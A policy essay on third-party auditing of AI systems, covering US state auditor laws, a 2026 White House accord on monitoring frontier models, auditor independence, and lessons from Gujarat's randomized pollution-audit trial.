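Hiring an IVO is voluntary. Early versions of the bill gave developers a strong reason to do so, because certification would have been a defence in lawsuits over harm from the certified model. Legislators later weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the enacted law, an audit that followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers now have less reason to hire an IVO, but the change is probably for the better, because a legal shield would have encouraged them to look for the most lenient one.

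Neither of the two laws, as enacted, sets out in any detail how to conduct an audit. Registration requires no proof of competence, and designation as an IVO is optional. The Transparency Coalition's description of the laws as establishing audit standards and a licensing process for IVOs therefore overstates what they do.

Virginia may go further. Its HB 797 directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition expects a bill in early 2027 if this goes to plan. Licensing would let the state reject incompetent auditors before they start work, whereas California, with its registry, mostly acts after a complaint.

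The first audits in Illinois begin on 1 January 2028, the day California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before its registry must exist, so neither will be ready in time. Even after 2029, an auditor working only under the Illinois law may not need to register in California, because AB 1405 appears to concern compliance with California's laws.

### The White House accord

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026. According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment. Both an internal team and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" are to check that the monitoring and controls work, and an independent committee of the company's board is to oversee the results. Mascellino (2026)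 reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

Avani Desai, the chief executive of the audit firm Schellman, complains that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do these assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai gives the example of a firm that helps design a developer's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then reports favourably on its own work.

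Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain if the accord demanded accredited auditors. Whatever Desai's motives, anyone can check the complaint against the accord. Neither webindia123 nor Mascellino reports a definition of independence or any qualification that an auditor must have. A definition would have taken little space, even in a two-page document. Anthropic's June proposal, for example, defined an independent evaluator as one with no financial interest in the developer and no major conflicts among the people doing the review. It also called for a "qualified" evaluator, but the passage that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes does not explain the word.

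Desai's commercial interest matters more for the proposed remedies. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation "where appropriate". Most of these measures would help readers of any audit, whoever did it. But a general rule that only accredited firms may conduct audits could exclude research groups such as METR, which found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's staff survey.

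Another gap in the accord, which gets little attention in the complaint, is that the outside auditor is to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. An ordinary control audit also covers whether a control is well designed. If a developer intended its monitoring to catch only the crudest misuse, even a good auditor could truthfully confirm that it was operating as intended. Better definitions of "independent" and "qualified" would not prevent this.

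The timetable makes the problem worse because the companies will choose auditors before they have settled what the auditors should check. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027. The audits themselves have no set completion date. An auditor hired in December could use the extra month to tell the company which of its draft standards are too vague to test, as long as the company still writes the standards itself.

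### Whether to fix standards now

The case for waiting is that nobody yet knows which tests work. In 2024 Anthropic argued that the way to find out what AI systems should be tested against was to prototype a testing regime and "generate evidence about it". Events since then support the worry about acting too early. Most of Anthropic's 2024 tests of autonomy are now too easy for its models, but if a law had made them compulsory that year, auditors might still be running them.

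Waiting to set standards also has risks. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. A-LIGN has an obvious interest in this argument, but the economics are sound. Suppose a thorough audit costs $1 million and a superficial one $300,000, and customers learn only that a developer "was audited". The developer saves $700,000 by choosing the superficial audit and is less likely to receive bad findings. Careful auditors then have to cut corners or lose the work, so audit practice could become less thorough as it matures.

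The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a blueprint for federal AI rules because it looked like a list of duties but was "really a sequence with unstated prerequisites". Third-party audits were among the requirements with such prerequisites. Industry groups can similarly argue that audits should not be compulsory until there are standards for them. Yet tech trade associations also opposed the July version of SB 813, which would have created a body to write the missing standards. They may have had good reasons, such as the cost of separate rules in each state. But opposing audits until standards exist, while also opposing a body to write them, would leave auditors without standards indefinitely.

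Much of the disagreement over standards disappears once people say which ones they mean. Rules for sampling, keeping records and disclosing gaps in access do not depend on how a model works, so there is little reason to delay them. A random sample of 59, for example, will support the same statistical conclusions in 2030 as it does now. Tests for dangerous abilities quickly become outdated, so a regulator should require auditors to publish and justify their methods without prescribing a particular test.

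Even with good engagement standards, auditors need criteria they can apply. Auditors of online platforms in the EU had fairly detailed rules on method, but most still avoided firm conclusions on systemic risk, perhaps partly because the duty was so vague. Legislators could begin with a few narrow criteria, such as whether the developer tested the version it released, and add harder ones as auditors learn how to judge them.

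### Accountants or technical evaluators

Accountants have habits that technical evaluators often lack. They plan their samples before looking, keep files that another auditor can check, and know what to do when a client withholds evidence. They also have more to lose. The Transparency Coalition points to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the books of Enron, an energy company brought down by fraud. However, Andersen was licensed, experienced and subject to detailed professional standards, but still approved Enron's accounts. It was punished after investors had lost their money, which is a worrying precedent for AI risks that could kill people.

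Technical evaluators know where models fail. An accountant could have checked the count in Anthropic's staff survey, but finding the gaps in the company's wider argument required METR's knowledge of AI research. But evaluators who are used to publishing research may not keep the records another auditor would need, and many have no professional body that could discipline them.

Desai argues that audits need both kinds of expertise, and that neither kind qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. This is right, but it leaves open who is in charge. If an accountant signs the report and a laboratory does the tests, the accountant may soften a technical finding without realising that it matters. It would be safer for each to sign their own part, and for the report to mention any disagreement. AB 1405 comes close to requiring a mixed team, since the people on an audit must collectively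 have the necessary skills, including any specialist ones. But accountants can satisfy that clause through their own profession's rules.

Measuring auditors' competence directly would also help. Laboratories that test food or blood commonly take part in proficiency schemes, in which an organiser sends each of them the same sample and compares the results. An agency could similarly give auditors a résumé-screening model with ten planted faults, such as a penalty for career breaks. If the pass mark were eight, an auditor with a 90% chance of finding each fault would pass about 93% of the time, and one with a 50% chance about 5% of the time. These rates hold only if finding one fault does not make finding another more likely, which is an optimistic assumption. The agency would also need new faults for each round, but the results would still be better evidence than a 500-word description. California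 could consider such a test when it decides what IVO applicants have to submit.

### One standard or one per sector

A single standard for all AI auditors would be simpler for companies and easier for readers to recognise. The résumé vendor may have customers in New York, California and Europe, and would rather explain its signed reviews to one auditor than to three. To reduce this duplication, SB 813 requires the agency, as far as practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and let reports prepared for similar requirements count towards its own.

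A single standard would have to be very general, however, because different audits require different expertise. An expert in selection rates and the four-fifths rule may know nothing about biological weapons, which an auditor who tests chatbots for dangerous knowledge may need to understand. The criteria differ even more. A gap of two percentage points between men and women matters in hiring, while a frontier developer's auditor may be looking for one serious failure in a million conversations.

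Accountants and certifiers already add specialised standards to a general one. ISAE 3000 sets the common rules for assurance, and ISAE 3402 adds rules for reports on service companies' controls. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers certifiers in general, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements for AI. AI auditing could do the same, with a common engagement standard and separate criteria and competence requirements for hiring, online platforms, medical devices and frontier models.

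Sector regulators would then have the difficult task of keeping their additions compatible. New York requires auditors to calculate a scoring rate using the median score, while an auditor elsewhere might need to use the employer's actual cut-off. One auditor could calculate both rates from the same 600 scores in an afternoon if the vendor and the employer had kept the scores and both regulators accepted the same file as evidence.

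## Who pays the auditor, and how independence is protected

An employer that needs a bias audit usually chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to hire the same firm again. Frontier developers in Illinois will do the same from 2028. Even a competent auditor may therefore have a reason to soften the result.

### Four conditions of independence

An auditor can be independent in some ways but not in others. It should have no financial stake in the result, should not audit its own work, and should not depend on the organization being audited for future business. That organization should not control what the auditor examines or publishes.

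Shares in the auditee are an obvious financial stake, but free computing credits are harder to judge. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the California State Senate's website, highlights the $400,000 of credits that METR received for its investigation of OpenAI's agents. METR used the credits for the investigation itself, so they were more like work equipment than a bonus. They would be more concerning if METR could have kept unused credits for other research, or if OpenAI could have cut them off partway through. A fixed allowance, agreed beforehand and expiring when the work ends, would avoid both problems.

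The credits also created a mild case of self-review, because METR spent them on an OpenAI model that had run some of the agents under investigation. Ordinary audit advice, which California's AB 1405 requires where appropriate, can also lead to self-review. If the résumé vendor adopts an auditor's plan for bias reviews in March, the same auditor may judge that plan in December. The law bars auditors from evaluating anything they "materially designed", which probably covers a detailed test plan but not a general suggestion.

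An audited organization can control an audit without changing its conclusions, by narrowing the scope or restricting access to the report. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit, but required anyone who wanted to read the result to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Redactions are harder to judge, because a developer has good reason to hide a security flaw that attackers could use. A sensible test is whether the auditor may tell readers that something was left out and how the omission affects the conclusion.

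Dependence on repeat business is the hardest condition to avoid, and banning fees that depend on the result does not remove it. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the client immediately by 50 percentage points would cost the auditor $500,000 in expected profit. Evaluators that charge nothing can face the same pressure if they need the company to invite them back.

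Credit ratings provide some evidence that this pressure matters. One study compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Better evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the High Court introduced yearly audits for highly polluting factories in 1996. Auditors visit each factory three times a year, measure pollutants in its smoke and wastewater, and report to the factory and the state regulator.

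The court had foreseen conflicts of interest. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But each plant still chose and paid its own auditor. Audits were priced at about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

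For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly moved 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities to the new system.

For these plants, the researchers chose the auditors at random and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

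Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the engineers found 19%. If plants had been adjusting their emissions to stay just within the law, the engineers would have found the same cluster.

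Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings in the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut this share by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Nicholas Ryan, one of the researchers, told the MIT Energy Initiative that auditors were not perfectly truthful but "more than three-quarters of the way there". Some audit firms worked in both systems at the same time and reported more accurately in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining it.

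Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of plants in the old system. J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong, puts the difference at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

This result is less certain than the one on false reports. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the gap. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, which is borderline statistically significant. But they had good reason to believe the extreme readings, because other samples from the same plants were also far above average.

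The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or ordered a power cut over 70% of the time when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time for readings up to one and a half times the limit. Rohini Pande, another of the researchers, told MIT News (2013) that some of the worst polluters found it cheaper to clean up than to try to persuade auditors to lie.

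The researchers tested the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses helped. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report if there were no rechecks, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned.

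More frequent inspections alone achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a longer report by the same team, describes a parallel experiment in which government inspectors visited half the plants about 3.1 times a year instead of 1.4. The inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary results pollution did not fall significantly. The new audit system also did not help with plants that filed no report, which made up about 30% of each group.

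The researchers tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state. Software now chooses each plant's auditor, so neither auditors nor officials can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price.

### What carries over to AI

J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* says it is reasonable to assume that similar reforms, suitably adapted, would produce similar results in other audit markets, but the journal article warns that the findings may not apply to other sectors. Whether they apply to AI depends largely on what the auditor has to measure.

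Bias audits are easier to repeat than pollution audits. A second auditor can recalculate an impact ratio from the same scores, whereas smoke may have changed since the first visit. If employers keep the scores, a regulator could pick one in five bias audits at random, have another firm repeat them, and pay the original auditors based on their accuracy.

By contrast, a second measurement can't show whether a frontier developer's safety framework is adequate, because there is no fixed limit to compare it with. If two auditors disagree, one may be biased, or one may have noticed something the other missed. Paying auditors a bonus for agreeing would encourage them to guess each other's conclusions. A regulator could still recheck the facts behind the judgment, such as how many of 200 test questions a model answered correctly.

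Random rechecks also work better when auditors have many clients. If each audit has a 20% chance of a recheck, an auditor who falsifies ten has an 89% chance of facing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An auditor whose only client is a frontier developer audited once a year would face a recheck every five years on average. But there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could recheck part of every audit.

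Assigning auditors to frontier developers at random is harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, all certified for the same kind of work, but only a laboratory with biologists should test a model for biological weapons risks. An auditor may also need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client is expensive.

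A regulator could test whether an AI auditor reports what it finds by secretly planting faults, like those in a competence test, in a résumé-screening model before a real audit. An economic theory suggests testing a cashier in a similar way, by secretly adding $20 to the till and seeing whether the cashier reports it. This kind of test is harder to run on pollution auditors because a regulator can hardly ask a factory to pollute more. The AI vendor would have to keep the planted faults secret, though, and might tip off an auditor it liked.

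A regulator must also act on honest reports. Gujarat's worst polluters had reason to expect penalties, whereas a New York employer with a very low impact ratio may face none. 3ie, which funded the trial, also notes that Gujarat had a history of court supervision and citizen activism, and that even the industries and auditors agreed the old system was failing. AI companies may be less willing to give up choosing their auditors.

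### The audit-washing argument

Before the trial, Gujarat's regulators, auditors and factories told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, but a factory could still meet its legal duty by filing one. Goodman and Trehu call a similar problem "audit-washing" in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, written before New York's hiring law took effect. They argue that a poor audit can be worse than none, because it lets a company take credit for scrutiny and can even be used to excuse the harm it should have exposed. If nobody has settled who should audit, what they should examine, why and how, the company can settle these questions in its own favour.

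One of their examples is Google, which had to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. One assessment suggested that Google had complied perfectly during a period when courts ruled against it several times, including in cases where it appeared to have broken wiretapping law. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals, much as the Illinois audits will.

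Facebook's civil rights audit, which ended in 2020, fits the argument less well, because a more independent auditor would not have solved the problem that Goodman and Trehu identify. The auditors published an 89-page report that called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Goodman and Trehu accept that the auditors were independent, but object that nothing obliged Facebook to act. The company said it would not make every change the auditors wanted.

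One reply is that even a weak audit can be useful. Facebook's audit gave its critics a detailed public document to quote against the company. Another reply is that professions take time to develop. Goodman and Trehu recount that when England first required financial audits in the mid-19th century, auditors had no uniform standards, established training or professional status. But this history is not very reassuring, since the United States made independent audits a general requirement for public companies only after the 1929 crash, and strengthened oversight of auditors after Enron.

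Opponents of regulation use a similar argument. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a registry of AI auditors without clear standards "will breed distrust". Goodman and Trehu share this worry, but they welcome compulsory audits and want lawmakers and the industry to supply the missing standards.

The Gujarat trial suggests that Goodman and Trehu are right about the danger but may expect too much from standards. Gujarat's auditors had qualifications, a standard report format and numerical limits, yet false reports were common until someone other than the audited firms chose, paid and checked the auditors. Goodman and Trehu discuss independence, but the trial suggests that it deserves at least as much attention as standards.

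### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Failure it prevents | Cost it brings |
|---|---|---|
| California's independence clauses | Obvious conflicts, such as auditing a system the auditor designed | Fewer experts are eligible |
| A pooled fund | Clients using the fee to put pressure on auditors | Someone has to set a fair fee and collect the money |
| Assignment by a regulator | Companies shopping for a lenient auditor | Poor matches, and time spent learning about new clients |
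| An oversight board | Bad audits that nobody rechecks | Inspectors come from the same small group of experts |
| Auditor liability | Careless or dishonest approval | Higher fees and overcautious reports |
| Protection for outside researchers | Companies controlling what anyone examines or publishes | Risks to privacy and security |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Collusion that the auditor and client both hide | Leaks and mistaken accusations |

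The text of AB 1405 published by CalMatters bars auditors from any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, though reasonable pay for the audit does not by itself count as one. People working on an audit may not seek or accept a job with the auditee. A firm also may not assign anyone who, as an employee of the auditee in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. An earlier version also banned auditors from working for the auditee for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped this, so auditors could apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

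SB 813 tells the state to consider whether the voluntary verifiers avoid results-based payments and any operational or management dependence on the company they assess. Verifiers may charge market rates and must report every year any relevant changes in their funding. Neither law explicitly limits how much of an auditor's income may come from one client or requires companies to change auditors. More importantly, both let the company choose its auditor. Gujarat required plants to change auditors, but auditors still filed false reports while the plants could choose them.

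A pooled fund and assignment by a regulator work best together. If the fund pays but the vendor chooses, the vendor can still pick a lenient firm. If the regulator assigns the auditor but the vendor negotiates the fee, the vendor can push the price so low that the auditor skips tests. For the trial, the researchers raised the money themselves but proposed that polluters pay in future. AI companies could likewise pay a compulsory levy.

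Assigning auditors could also give officials too much influence over who sees a company's secrets. A random draw among qualified firms would limit this. Goodman and Trehu describe another proposal, from Ben Wagner and colleagues, for "auditing intermediaries" that are independent of both governments and companies. Such a body could run the draw and keep sensitive data safe.

In 2002, after Enron collapsed, the United States created a private non-profit board to oversee the auditors of public companies. The board decides who may audit these companies, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also supported requiring companies to rotate auditors, but Congress did not adopt this. A similar board for AI could catch more bad audits than California's complaint-based registry, especially if its inspectors repeated some of the tests as well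 as reading the files.

Financial auditors can be liable to investors and regulators if they miss misstatements or knowingly help with fraud. Goodman and Trehu warn that without clear standards, fear of liability could make AI auditors so cautious that their reports are useless. Liability is also a weak deterrent for the largest risks. An audit firm with $50 million in assets and insurance could pay no more than that in damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no more reason to prevent a $1 billion disaster than a $50 million one.

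Outside researchers do not need a contract, so the company cannot threaten to withdraw one. But in the United States they have risked prosecution under computer crime law for collecting data without consent. In *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge ruled that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under this law. The ruling helps people who test public systems, but it does not give them access to a developer's internal records.

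Whistleblowers can reveal what those records leave out. Under AB 1405, a registered auditor may not stop its employees from reporting violations of the law to the authorities, or retaliate against those who do. This would protect a junior analyst who reported a manager for deleting a bad finding to please the résumé vendor, but an engineer at the vendor who reported colleagues for hiding 30 unsigned updates from the auditor would have to rely on other laws.
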